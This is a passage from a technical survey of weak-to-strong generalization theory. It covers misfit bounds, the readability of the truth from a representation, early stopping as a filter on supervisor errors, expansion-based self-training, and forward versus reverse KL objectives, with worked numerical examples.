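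Unlike squared error, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For a student at 0.9 and a supervisor at 0.2, KL(supervisor, student) is about 1.36 and KL(student, supervisor) about 1.15. The projection argument carries over if the student minimizes the second of these, with its own prediction in first place. If its set of functions is also convex and contains the truth, then

student cross-entropy ≤ supervisor cross-entropy − KL(student, supervisor)

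where both cross-entropies are against the truth. Ordinary training minimizes KL(supervisor, student) instead, so this guarantee does not cover it. The objective that the theorem does cover is the reverse cross-entropy described earlier, minus the student's entropy.

Convexity is a bigger obstacle, because the average of two linear classification heads is generally not another one. Each head passes its output through the function σ to get a probability. Suppose two heads read a single feature x, and one switches from no to yes around x = −5 and the other around x = 5. Their average rises to about 0.5, stays there between the two points and then rises to 1, which no single head can do.

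Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student use a weighted average of k heads. For two classes, the inequality then holds up to an error term proportional to 1/√k, provided regularization keeps the heads' predictions away from 0 and 1. With c classes, the term is proportional to √(c/k), so the result offers little assurance for a dataset such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, when k is 100.

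Using a mixture of heads weakens the restriction somewhat, because a mixture can express functions that no single head can, and some of these may be supervisor errors. If the mixture can express the supervisor's whole function, the best fit is a perfect copy and the gain is zero. The reversed objective is also harder to optimize than ordinary cross-entropy on a linear head, so training may not find the best fit that the theorem assumes. Finally, the guarantee concerns loss rather than accuracy, and a student can lower its cross-entropy by becoming less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

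*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* does not require convexity. It averages over many repetitions of the experiment, in which both the supervisor and the student vary. Its inequality has an explicit error term, which vanishes if the student matches the average of all the supervisors that could have led to it. In that case, the gain is the amount by which those supervisors differ from their average. Dropping convexity does not make systematic errors easier to remove, because a mistake that all those supervisors share adds nothing to this variation, and the student keeps it.

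### Whether the truth must be linearly readable

For a linear head, the original inequality assumes that some weighted sum of the numbers in the representation gives exactly the correct answer. A representation can fail this condition even if it contains all the information needed for the answer.

Suppose the representation consists of two independent features, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The correct answer is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so no weighted sum of a and b correlates with it. If the supervisor's answers are 0.8 times the truth plus 0.3a, its mean squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The best linear fit to its labels is 0.3a, which contains the supervisor's mistake but none of its correct signal, and has an error of 1 + 0.3² = 1.09.

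Adding the product ab to the representation would make the truth linearly readable, but the student could then also express the supervisor's answers exactly. It would copy them and have an error of 0.13. Linear readability ensures that the student can express the truth, but to improve on the supervisor, the student must also be unable to express some of the supervisor's errors.

Approximate readability is enough for a weaker guarantee. Let ε be the error of the best function available to the student, which is the strong ceiling's error if data are unlimited. Charikar and colleagues show that the inequality still holds with an added penalty of order √ε. For a linear head, the formula with s′ and t′ gives a more exact limit, because 2 s′·t′ can be at most

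2 √(ε × misfit)

Because the penalty grows with the square root of ε, even a small ε can remove much of the gain. With a misfit of 0.25 and an ε of 0.01, the penalty can reach 0.10, or 40% of the gain that the misfit would otherwise guarantee. At an ε of 0.0625, it can cancel the gain completely. In general, a gain is certain only if the misfit is more than four times ε.

These are worst cases, where the part of the supervisor's answers that the student cannot express lines up perfectly with the part of the truth that the student is missing. If the two point in opposite directions, the student gains more than the misfit. With a finite number of weak labels, the general bound has further penalties that shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the penalties takes 16 times as many labels.

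The available experiments suggest that the penalty is often significant. In simulations with 100 artificial tasks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, but the match was looser when they trained linear heads on MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules. If the inequality held exactly, supervisor error minus misfit would be an upper limit on the student's error. On the Lipop dataset, this limit was 0.90 for the best student, whose actual error was 1.07. On the ESOL dataset, the limit was negative for four of the eight supervisors, although a squared error cannot be negative. Choosing the student with the lowest limit still identified the best of the eight on both datasets, but not on a third, FreeSolv. Computing the limit requires some true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

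Mulgund and Pabbaraju found a similar discrepancy on language and image tasks, where the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They attribute much of it to imperfect readability, since the students had a considerable test loss even when trained on true labels. When they scored supervisor and student against the predictions of the best such student instead of the truth, gain and misfit agreed much better. This supports their explanation, but the closer agreement is not evidence about any part of the truth that the student cannot express, such as the 0.5 in the three-coordinate example.

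The truth is not always easier to read from a larger student's representation. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their simulations, so that shallow networks learned from deep ones, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened with the original roles when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples each to five tasks of 250, because the deeper network then learned the worse representation. They conclude that "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation, not only to its expressive power.

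Researchers who have true labels can test readability directly. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) does this with linear probes on each layer at successive pretraining checkpoints, scored on a held-out fifth of the data. A high score would show that a linear head can come close to expressing the truth, but not whether it can also express the supervisor's errors.

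A better representation could make both the truth and the supervisor's errors easier to express. There is some evidence that it helps more with the truth. Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 as the supervisor on four language datasets and found that larger students from the same model family had both a larger misfit and a lower test loss. So the larger students copied less, although part of their misfit may be due to the difficulty of optimizing the reversed objective.

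## Theory of early stopping and regularization: errors the student learns late

A restricted head keeps every supervisor error that it can express. Early stopping can remove some of those errors because gradient descent learns some things faster than others. If the student learns the truth sooner than the supervisor's errors, at some point in training it will have learned most of the truth and few of the errors. A ridge penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, has a similar effect.

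### Gradient descent as a filter

Consider a student with a linear head on frozen, uncorrelated features. It trains on squared error and has unlimited weak labels. Each feature defines a direction, whose strength λ is the feature's average square over the inputs. For one direction, let s be the size of the supervisor's answer and p the size of the student's, both measured by how much they contribute to the prediction. A gradient step of size η changes p to

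p − ηλ(p − s)

The scale of the feature matters twice, once in the gradient and again when the changed weight multiplies the feature, which is why its square λ appears. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between student and supervisor by 1 − ηλ. If the student starts from zero and ηλ is below 1, then after T steps

p = [1 − (1 − ηλ)^T] · s

The term in brackets is the fraction of the direction the student has learned. With η = 0.5, the student learns half of a direction of strength 1 in a single step, but takes 14 steps to learn half of a direction of strength 0.1.

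With a ridge penalty of μ times the sum of the squared weights, a student that trains to convergence ends up at

p = [λ / (λ + μ)] · s

Both formulas leave strong directions nearly unchanged and shrink weak ones. A ridge penalty of μ corresponds roughly to stopping after 1/(ημ) steps, although the ridge formula separates strong from weak directions less sharply.

### A ten-step example

Suppose the truth has size 1 along one direction, and the supervisor's error has size 0.5 along another. The supervisor's squared error is 0.25. The student trains for ten steps with η = 0.5.

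If the truth has strength 1 and the error 0.1, the student learns 99.9% of the truth and 40% of the error. Its squared error is about (0.4 × 0.5)², or 0.04. If the strengths are swapped, it learns 40% of the truth and nearly all of the error, for a squared error of about 0.6² + 0.5², or 0.61.

| Steps | Truth 1, error 0.1 | Truth 0.1, error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
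| 10 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| No stopping | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At full convergence, both students are copies of the supervisor. In the left column, it is best to stop after four steps, and stopping after ten gives about three times as much error. In the right column, no stopping time brings the student's error below 0.25, so it is best to train to convergence. A ridge penalty of 0.2, which corresponds to ten steps, gives an error of 0.06 in the left column and 0.62 in the right.

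Stopping early can also help a little when both directions are equally strong. A student that has learned 80% of each has a squared error of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. This gain comes only from shrinking answers that were too large overall, so multiplying the supervisor's answers by 0.8 would achieve the same. On a yes-or-no task, this shrinking would not correct any answers, because every sign stays the same. Apart from this effect, stopping early helps only when the student learns the truth faster than the error.

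### Where a small supervisor's errors lie

In at least one setting, the favorable case arises without anyone arranging it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer. Training adjusts only the second layer, so the supervisor and student are both linear in their features and differ only in how many features they have. The supervisor has a limited number of units and trains on true labels until it reaches the lowest error it can. The student has infinitely many units and learns from the supervisor in infinitesimally small steps, so the learned fraction becomes 1 − e^(−λt), where t is training time.

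They assume that the truth lies entirely along the student's strongest directions. The supervisor can only combine its random functions, and in general no combination equals the truth exactly. Even the best combination has some weight along every direction, including the many weak ones where the truth has none. Its weight along those weak directions is error, and a student that stops training in time will have absorbed little of it. Unlike the students behind the misfit inequality, this student could express the supervisor's function exactly, and with unlimited training it would.

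Medvedev and colleagues proved that the ratio of student error to supervisor error goes to zero as the supervisor gets wider, so PGR approaches 1. The result holds for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The true function must be an even polynomial of degree at most k, plus an optional linear part, and the supervisor needs on the order of d^(2k) units, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the true function is quadratic and d is 32, that is about a million units.

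The effect seems to appear well before that. In simulations with 32 dimensions, a linear truth and supervisors of only 16 to 256 units, the best student's error followed the curve 1.18 × (supervisor error)^1.85. On that curve, a supervisor with an error of 0.2 could train a student with an error of about 0.06. The proven exponent is 1.49, and the proof also assumes Gaussian universality, meaning that the features can be replaced by Gaussian ones without changing the expected error.

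For linear networks, they proved an exponent of 2, up to logarithmic factors, without that assumption. The theorem covers a particular spectrum in which k directions have strength 1 and the rest are much weaker. For example, with 1,000 weak directions, each weak direction has strength 0.01 and the supervisor has 100 units.

### A limit on the gain

A squared error turns out to be about the best the student can hope for, and a weaker version of the limit takes only a few lines to derive. Let the truth have an average square of 1, which is also the error of a model that answers zero to everything. The supervisor in this setting is the projection of the truth onto the functions it can express. If its error is L, Pythagoras' theorem gives its answers an average square of 1 − L. The student starts from zero and its filter only shrinks what the supervisor provides, so its answers are no larger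 overall. A function of size √(1 − L) cannot be closer than 1 − √(1 − L) to a truth of size 1. Therefore

student error ≥ [1 − √(1 − L)]²

For a single student, Medvedev and colleagues proved the stricter bound

student error ≥ [√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)]² / 4

which is never below three quarters of L². The weaker bound still holds for a chain in which each student trains the next, however long the chain is. The table gives both, along with the highest PGR that one student could reach if the strong ceiling had no error.

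| Supervisor error | Lowest error, one student | Highest PGR, one student | Lower bound for a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.91 | 0.003 |

A supervisor that has barely learned the task cannot train an accurate student in this setting. But the bound applies only to a student that starts from zero and learns everything from the labels, so it does not cover a pretrained model whose answers are partly correct before it is trained on weak labels. The bound also concerns squared error, and a student whose answers are much too small in magnitude may still have the right sign on most inputs.

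### How exactly training must stop

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyzed other stopping times. They found that the supervisor's limited width acts on the truth much like a ridge penalty. Along a direction of strength λ, the supervisor misses a fraction ν/(λ + ν) of the truth, where ν is roughly the strength of the weakest direction it has enough units to learn. The supervisor's errors are concentrated in directions with strength near ν, so a student that stops training before it learns those directions avoids most of the errors.

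On the sphere, the student learns simple functions first, in order of their degree. Take a truth of degree 2 and a supervisor with d⁵ units, whose error shrinks as d⁻³ when the number of dimensions grows. The formulas of Oliveira and Paquette then give these rates:

| Highest degree the student has learned | How the student's error scales |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does not shrink |
| 2 | d⁻⁶ |
| 4 | d⁻⁵ |
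| 6 | d⁻³, like the supervisor's |

ReLU networks of this kind contain no odd degrees above 1, so the next degree after 2 is 4. The window for stopping is wide, because getting from degree 2 to degree 4 multiplies the training time by about d², which is 10,000 in 100 dimensions. Stopping at degree 4 still beats the supervisor by a large margin.

The margin can narrow when the truth has several parts. Suppose the truth is mostly of degree 2, with a small degree-4 part whose share of the truth's average square is proportional to d⁻⁵. The same supervisor can learn both parts, and the student could achieve the full squared improvement if the truth consisted of either part alone. But by the time the student has learned the small part, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's degree-4 errors about the large part, so the best error it can achieve is d⁻⁵ rather than d⁻⁶.

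A narrower supervisor, with d³ units, cannot learn the degree-4 part at all. If that part's share is proportional to 1/d, it makes up most of the supervisor's error. The student can filter out the supervisor's mistakes but cannot learn the missing part from it, so no stopping time improves on the supervisor by more than a constant factor.

These rates come from approximate formulas for the errors. Oliveira and Paquette did not prove that the formulas hold for the actual networks, but simulations in up to 28 dimensions matched them closely.

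In practice a supervisor's errors may come from noisy training data rather than from too few units. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyzed this case for linear regression. The supervisor trains on N noisy true labels, and the student then makes a single pass over weakly labeled examples, so that the number of examples is also the number of steps. Both models can express the truth, which lies within their strongest directions. If the student has learned k directions, its error is roughly

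k/N + (k₀/k)^(2a) · N^(−(b − 1)/b)

Here k₀ is the number of directions that contain the truth, and the i-th direction has strength i^(−a) for the student and i^(−b) for the supervisor. The first term is the supervisor's noise along the directions the student has learned, which the student copies in full. The second is the noise from the remaining directions, which is heavily damped. Training longer raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best stopping point is at an intermediate training time.

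At that point, PGR's shortfall from 1 shrinks as N to the power −2a/[b(2a + 1)], up to logarithmic factors. If a and b are both 2, the exponent is −0.4, so giving the supervisor ten times as many true labels cuts the shortfall by about 60%.

Wu and colleagues also proved that the student beats the supervisor, on average, for any number of weak labels above some threshold. This is compatible with the need for early stopping, because overtraining can remove most of the student's gain without making it worse than the supervisor. In the favorable ten-step example, the student is ahead from the second step onwards, but by step 100 its error is 0.247, against the supervisor's 0.25.

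### Fitting the correct labels and not the wrong ones

In all of these models the features stay fixed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a result for a student that learns its own features, a small two-layer image network with ReLU units. Each image has two patches that carry information about the class and one patch of pure noise. The informative patches can be easy or hard, much as a dog's face is easier to recognize than its tail. The hard pattern appears in both a positive and a negative version, so the supervisor, a linear network, cannot classify images by it. On images with only hard patches, the supervisor's labels are no better than random guesses.

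Images with both an easy and a hard patch make the gain possible. The supervisor labels them correctly because it recognizes the easy patch, and the student learns from those labels to recognize the hard patch as well. The student can then classify images that contain only the hard patch. In the linear theories, by contrast, a student never learns a part of the truth that the supervisor cannot represent.

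If weak labels are plentiful, at some point in training the student gives the true answer for every training image, including those with wrong weak labels. Its error on new images at that point is close to zero. The theorem assumes that easy patterns are easier to learn than hard ones because of their frequency and contrast, and that mixed images are much more common than images with only hard patches.

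In a simulation with 20,000 weak labels, the student first reached almost perfect test accuracy, then got worse as it fit the remaining labels. Oh and colleagues did not prove that this must happen, but they suggest that once the student fits the correct labels, those examples produce only small gradients, so the larger gradients from the wrong labels come to dominate the updates.

With fewer labels the order reverses, and the student memorizes images by their noise patches before it has fully learned the patterns. That isn't necessarily harmful, since the noise patch in one image contains no information about other images. A student with 2,000 weak labels fitted all of them, including the wrong ones, and was still more accurate than its supervisor. A student with only 75 labels learned too little about the hard patterns and was no more accurate than its supervisor.

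### Gains without stopping, and losses from more labels

A student can therefore train to convergence and still improve on its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines this possibility in linear regression, with no early stopping or ridge penalty and a student no more capable than its supervisor. Only the number of weak labels, m, limits the student.

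If the number of labels m is at least the number of input dimensions d, the labels determine the supervisor's function, and the converged student is an exact copy. If m is smaller, many functions fit the labels, and the student learns the one with the smallest weights. On average, it then keeps only a fraction of the supervisor's weight along each direction. These fractions are larger for stronger directions and sum to m. The number of labels therefore has much the same effect as training time. With few labels, the student learns mainly the strong directions, and with each additional label it learns more of the weak ones.

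In one simulation with 400 dimensions, the supervisor had learned from 200 noisy labels. The student did worse than the supervisor when trained on fewer than about 38 weak labels and better when trained on more, though the gain must vanish by 400. When the supervisor had learned from noisier labels, the student did better than it with only one or two weak labels, and again with more than about 29. If all directions are equally strong, the student keeps the same fraction m/d of each, and the paper concludes that no gain is possible without an explicit ridge penalty.

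The paper then gives the student more random features than its supervisor, so the student's width becomes a second limit. The scarcer of labels and features determines how much of the supervisor's error the student copies. Suppose the true signal lies in 20 of 400 dimensions, the supervisor has 16 random features and the student has 320. The paper's formulas predict a gain with 45 to 143 weak labels, no gain with 144 to 648, and a gain again with more than 648.

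The gap in the middle includes the point where the student has as many labels as features, and the student's error becomes extremely large near that point. Above the gap, the student is limited more by its number of features than by its number of labels, and more labels only reduce the noise in what it learns. With 200 labels, the same formulas predict a gain for students with 26 to 94 features and for students with more than 430.

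These results show that early stopping is unnecessary, but the student still needs some limit on what it can learn from the supervisor. If both its width and its number of labels exceed the number of dimensions, it copies the supervisor exactly and the gain is zero.

They also explain why more weak labels can hurt. Unlike randomly flipped labels, a trained supervisor's errors do not average out, and more labels let the student reproduce them in finer detail. The paper cites language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which more labels from a weaker model eventually eliminated the student's gain.

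A small image experiment by Oh and colleagues shows a similar rise and fall. They put pairs of handwritten digits side by side, dimmed some of the digits to make them hard, and had the models judge whether both digits were odd or both even. Every student trained for 300 epochs.

| Weak labels | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
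| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the standard deviation of the students' accuracy across runs was 1.2 to 4 points, as large as most of the differences.

### Errors along strong directions

All of these results assume that the truth, or enough of it, lies in directions the student learns early, and that much of the supervisor's error lies in directions it learns late. Wu and colleagues provide some support for the first assumption. They counted how many of the strongest directions each of several pretrained image models needed to keep 90% of its performance on a task, and found that the better models needed fewer. But this measures which directions matter for the task, and the supervisor's mistakes could lie in the same ones.

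The strength of a direction reflects how much a feature varies across inputs, which may be unrelated to the task. A language model's representation might vary more with the length of an answer than with its correctness. If the supervisor prefers long answers, the student could learn that preference before it learns to recognize correct answers, as in the right-hand column of the ten-step example. Stopping early would then keep the supervisor's bias and lose part of the true signal. A ridge penalty would have the same problem.

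Perhaps more often, the error is spread over both kinds of direction. Suppose the truth has strength 1 and the supervisor's squared error of 0.25 consists of 0.15 along another direction of strength 1 and 0.10 along one of strength 0.1. After ten steps, the student has left out most of the weak part of the error but almost none of the strong part, so an error of about 0.17 remains. Stopping sooner would leave out a little more of the weak part, but the student learns the strong part exactly as fast as the truth, so stopping early enough to reduce one would also reduce the other.

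The copyable errors described earlier, such as judging an image by its background, are probably of this strong kind when the background is prominent in the student's representation. The order in which the student learns the background and the object matters, and it depends on the task and the pretraining as much as on the model's size.

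## Theory of self-training: when confidence corrects errors

On an isolated example, the confidence loss preserves whatever answer the student already has. It can correct an answer only if training on other examples changes that answer, which requires the student to treat the examples as related. Self-training, in which a model trains on its own predictions or those of an earlier model, relies on the same effect. Several theories describe when self-training raises accuracy.

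### Neighbors that share an answer

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) assigns each input a neighborhood, such as the set of its fluent paraphrases. Suppose the student always gives neighbors the same answer. If the weak supervisor labels a review incorrectly but labels one of its paraphrases correctly, the student cannot fit both labels. With enough such pairs, a student that fits most of the correct labels must disagree with many of the wrong ones. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction.

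Expansion measures how well the two kinds of input are connected. Take all the inputs of one true class, and let α be the share with a wrong weak label. For a set U of correctly labeled inputs, expansion with constants c and q means that

share of wrongly labeled inputs with a neighbor in U > c × (U's share of the correctly labeled inputs)

whenever U makes up more than a fraction q of the correctly labeled inputs. The condition need not hold for every conceivable U. It only has to hold for sets that some available student could answer correctly and consistently.

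Suppose c is 0.9 and a class has 1,000 inputs, of which the supervisor labels 800 correctly and 200 wrongly. A consistent student that gets the 800 right must also correct more than 180 of the 200, so it cannot copy the supervisor, however long it trains.

For a student that misses some of the 800 too, Lang and colleagues proved a general bound. Let D be the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and r the share on which it is inconsistent with some neighbor. Then

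student error ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αr] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

The bound requires α to be below one half. It also requires the inputs with a disagreement or an inconsistency to make up at most 1 − q − α of the class. In the example, a student that disagrees with 22% of the weak labels has these limits on its error:

| Expansion c | Fully consistent student | Inconsistent on 10% of inputs |
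|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| 0.7 | 17.4% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 25.4% | 28.3% |

The supervisor's error is 20%, so the theorem guarantees an improvement in only three of the six cells. A more general version allows the student's prediction on an input to differ from its predictions on a few of that input's neighbors, but it requires expansion to hold even after a small share of the links between neighbors is removed.

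Lang and colleagues tested the bound on movie reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" occurred, and their student was a linear head on SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into a list of numbers. They generated neighbors with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. The rule mislabeled 11% of the negative reviews it covered. For these reviews, measured expansion was 0.85, the bound on the student's error was 5%, and its actual error was 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and expansion was 0.50. The bound was 37% and the student's error was 35%, slightly worse than the rule's.

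The theory thus separated the class with correction from the class without it, but two classes are a weak test. The search for the worst-connected set was also heuristic, so the true expansion may be lower. Finally, both published bounds match the formula with r set to about zero, but a real student is unlikely to be perfectly consistent.

A student can copy the supervisor's errors when they follow a feature that the student also has. For example, a student that reads reviews as word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly. Replacing "horrible" with a synonym would then change the student's answer, so the student would be inconsistent and the theorem would offer no useful limit. If the paraphrases never changed those two words, the student would be consistent, but no wrongly labeled review would have a correctly labeled neighbor.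 Expansion would then be zero, so the theorem would not help either.

The theorem applies to any student, including one trained with the confidence loss as Burns and colleagues used it, but it doesn't show that the auxiliary term helps. The term doesn't compare neighbors, and it can increase D by preserving disagreements, and a larger D loosens the bound. Rewarding confidence might still help if the classes form separate clusters, as Grandvalet and Bengio assumed.

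### Adding consistency to the objective

Burns and colleagues cite two earlier theories of self-training. One of them, *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020), includes consistency in the training objective. It penalizes disagreement with the given labels and any change in the model's answer when an input is slightly perturbed or altered by data augmentation. Two inputs are neighbors if such alterations can turn them into the same input.

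Their expansion condition requires every sufficiently small set of inputs within a class to have a neighborhood at least c times as large, with c above 3. If the supervisor mislabels a set V and nothing else in the class, V's neighbors must include correctly labeled inputs amounting to at least c − 1 times the size of V. A consistent student that kept the mistakes on V would get all those neighbors wrong. It would match the supervisor's labels on V but contradict them on more than twice as many other inputs, so correcting V gives the lower loss.

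Two further requirements concern the starting labels and the classes. The supervisor must be wrong on less than a third of every class, and few inputs may lie close to another class. Let μ be the share for which a permitted alteration changes the true answer. The student that minimizes the combined objective then satisfies

student error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × supervisor error + [2c / (c − 1)] × μ

When c is 6, μ is 0.1% and the supervisor is wrong on 10% of each class, the student's error is at most about 4.2%. The formula caps c at 1 divided by the supervisor's highest error rate in any class, so if the supervisor is wrong on 20% of each class, c is at most 5 and the bound cannot fall below 10%. At c = 3 the first factor is 1, and the bound no longer guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor.

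A copyable error can meet the average accuracy requirement and still violate expansion. Suppose the supervisor mislabels every photograph of a cow on a beach. If the augmentations don't change the background, those photographs may neighbor only one another. Their neighborhood is then no larger than the set itself, so c is 1. Augmentations that replace the background could connect them to correctly labeled cows, but the developer would have to know to replace the background.

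This theorem covers an objective related to the published confidence loss, which lacks the theorem's consistency term. Without that term, a perfect copy of the supervisor would minimize the objective of Wei and colleagues. The theorem also describes the minimum of an objective that counts disagreements, whereas a real student follows gradients of the cross-entropy.

### Dropping a spurious feature

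The other theory has no consistency term and is closer to the auxiliary term. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) study a linear classifier trained on labeled data in which a spurious feature happened to correlate with the answer. The classifier then trains to become more confident on unlabeled data in which that feature is independent of both the answer and the useful features. They ask whether the classifier stops using the spurious feature.

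Let ℓ be the classifier's log-odds for yes. Instead of the exact entropy, Chen and colleagues minimize

e^(−|ℓ|)

which behaves similarly and is easier to analyze. They show that this is equivalent to training on the classifier's own rounded answers and updating those answers after every step. The auxiliary term of the confidence loss also uses updated rounded answers. With its threshold fixed at 0.5, it works out to ln(1 + e^(−|ℓ|)), which is nearly the same function when the student is confident.

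Suppose the useful features put an input's log-odds at 2, and the spurious feature adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average loss is (e^(−1) + e^(−3)) / 2, or about 0.21, compared with e^(−2), or about 0.14, without the spurious feature, so training reduces the spurious feature's weight. If the useful features put the log-odds at 0 instead, the loss is about 0.37 with the spurious feature and 1 without it. Training then increases the weight, because moving the log-odds away from 0 in either direction makes the classifier more confident.

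Confident examples therefore remove the feature and uncertain ones reinforce it. For the first effect to win, Chen and colleagues place three requirements on the starting classifier:

- If its whole weight vector has length 1, the part on the useful features must have length at least 1/2.
- The spurious features must contribute little variation to its output.
- Its average loss must be small enough that it is already fairly confident within every cluster of the data.

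The useful features must also form well-separated clusters without sharp isolated spikes. Otherwise, a large group of very confident examples could contribute almost no gradient while a small uncertain group increased the spurious weight. When all these conditions hold, training drives the spurious weight to zero. In a simpler case with one useful feature, the classifier also becomes as accurate as any linear classifier.

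Their experiments with small neural networks are consistent with the requirement that the starting classifier be reasonably accurate. They colored handwritten digits so that color matched the digit 95% of the time in the labeled data but was uninformative in the unlabeled data. Self-training raised accuracy on the unlabeled data from 82% to 91%. When color matched the digit 97% of the time in the labeled data, the starting classifier's accuracy on the unlabeled data was only 72%, and self-training lowered it to 67%.

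A weakly supervised student could meet these requirements if it used the supervisor's misleading feature only slightly. Suppose the supervisor prefers long answers, the student has picked up a mild version of this preference, and length is unrelated to correctness. Training only for confidence might remove the preference. But the confidence loss also trains the student on the weak labels, which reinforce the preference on the same inputs where the auxiliary term would have to remove it. The theorem does not include a loss on weak labels. Chen and colleagues kept a loss on labeled data in one of their experiments, on photographs of celebrities, but those labels were correct and belonged to other photographs. Their theorem is therefore evidence about the auxiliary term alone and does not show what the full confidence loss does.

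### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Another way to rely less on doubtful labels is to change the loss that measures the student's distance from them. Forward KL divergence is KL(supervisor, student), and minimizing it is the same as ordinary cross-entropy training. Reverse KL divergence is KL(student, supervisor). On a single example, both are minimized when the student's probability equals the weak label. Their minima differ when the student can't match the labels of related examples all at once.

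Suppose the student cannot tell three inputs apart, so it must give them all the same probability of yes, and the weak supervisor's probabilities are 0.95, 0.25 and 0.25. Minimizing forward KL gives the ordinary average, about 0.48, so the student answers no. Minimizing reverse KL averages the log-odds instead, which gives about 0.56, so the student answers yes because the one confident label outweighs the two less confident ones.

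*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* argues that reverse KL limits the damage from uncertain weak labels. In ordinary distillation, where a strong model teaches a weak one, small probabilities contain useful information, for example that a cat resembles a tiger more than a dog. A weak supervisor's small probabilities are more likely to be noise. Forward KL makes the student give weight to all of them, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the answers in which the supervisor is confident.

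The argument assumes that the supervisor's confident answers are usually right. Reverse KL corrects two errors if the correct answer to the three inputs is yes, but if the correct answer is no, it spreads one confident mistake to two inputs that the supervisor had right. A supervisor may well be confident in an error that the student can copy, because it has learned to rely on the misleading feature.

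*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* proves a narrower form of robustness for reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL plus the student's entropy. Suppose every label of 1 becomes 0.55 and every label of 0 becomes 0.45. For a group of inputs that were all labeled 1, the loss-minimizing prediction falls to 0.55 under ordinary cross-entropy but stays at 1 under reverse cross-entropy. The student therefore recovers from uniformly underconfident labels. Reverse cross-entropy does not correct labels on the wrong side of 0.5, and even a weak label of 0.51 slowly pulls the student towards complete confidence.

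The strongest theoretical claim for reverse KL in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* is that when a student trains only its last linear layer, its loss is below the supervisor's by at least KL(student, supervisor). Mulgund and Pabbaraju also derived this inequality. It rests on the same assumptions in both papers, including convexity, so it does not cover an ordinary linear classification head. The paper's more general bounds drop these assumptions, but they have the same form for forward and reverse losses and do not guarantee a gain for either.

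The published confidence loss uses forward cross-entropy for both terms, so none of these guarantees applies to it. Experiments that replace the weak-label term with a reverse loss give more direct evidence than the theory does.

### The average supervisor and the student's entropy

The Bregman analysis also contains an argument for confidence itself. Its error term vanishes when the student matches the posterior-mean supervisor, which is the average of all the supervisors that could have led to that student, weighted by how likely each one is. For results about cross-entropy against the truth, the average is over log-odds.

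Suppose two supervisors are equally likely, and they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to yes on an input whose correct answer is yes. A student that averages their log-odds assigns 0.75. Its loss is about 0.29, which is 0.11 lower than the supervisors' mean loss of about 0.40. If the supervisors instead assign 0.1 and 0.3, the student assigns 0.18. Its loss is still slightly lower than their mean, 1.72 against 1.75, but it answers incorrectly because both supervisors favored the wrong answer.

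Student size enters as a way of meeting the posterior-mean condition. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* works this out for ridge regression with squared error, where the student has a fixed random first layer. The supervisor's weights vary randomly with variance B, and there are fewer weak labels than input dimensions, in the ratio γ. As the student becomes much wider than the input, its distance from the posterior-mean supervisor vanishes, while its misfit with the actual supervisor approaches

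B(1 − γ)

This limit is also the gain. It explains why a large student may not become a perfect copy of its supervisor, but the example is quite special. The example assumes that the part common to all the supervisors has a bounded total size, and in high dimensions that part contributes almost nothing to their output. The student improves mainly by leaving out random variation, and a model that always answered zero would have a lower error than either the student or its supervisor. Making the student larger does not increase the gain, which settles at its lowest value as the misfit falls.

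The paper conjectures a similar result for cross-entropy but does not prove it. In a partial check, training students on the averaged predictions of several supervisors lowered their test loss, mainly by reducing variance. However, the larger part of the loss in the paper's decomposition was bias, which averaging does not reduce.

For cross-entropy, the inequality takes this form, averaged over repetitions of the experiment:

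student loss ≤ supervisor loss − reverse cross-entropy + student entropy + residual

Here the reverse cross-entropy is between student and supervisor, and the residual measures how far the student is from its posterior-mean supervisor. The student's entropy appears with a plus sign, so lowering it tightens the bound if the other terms stay the same. The paper points to the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues as a method that does this.

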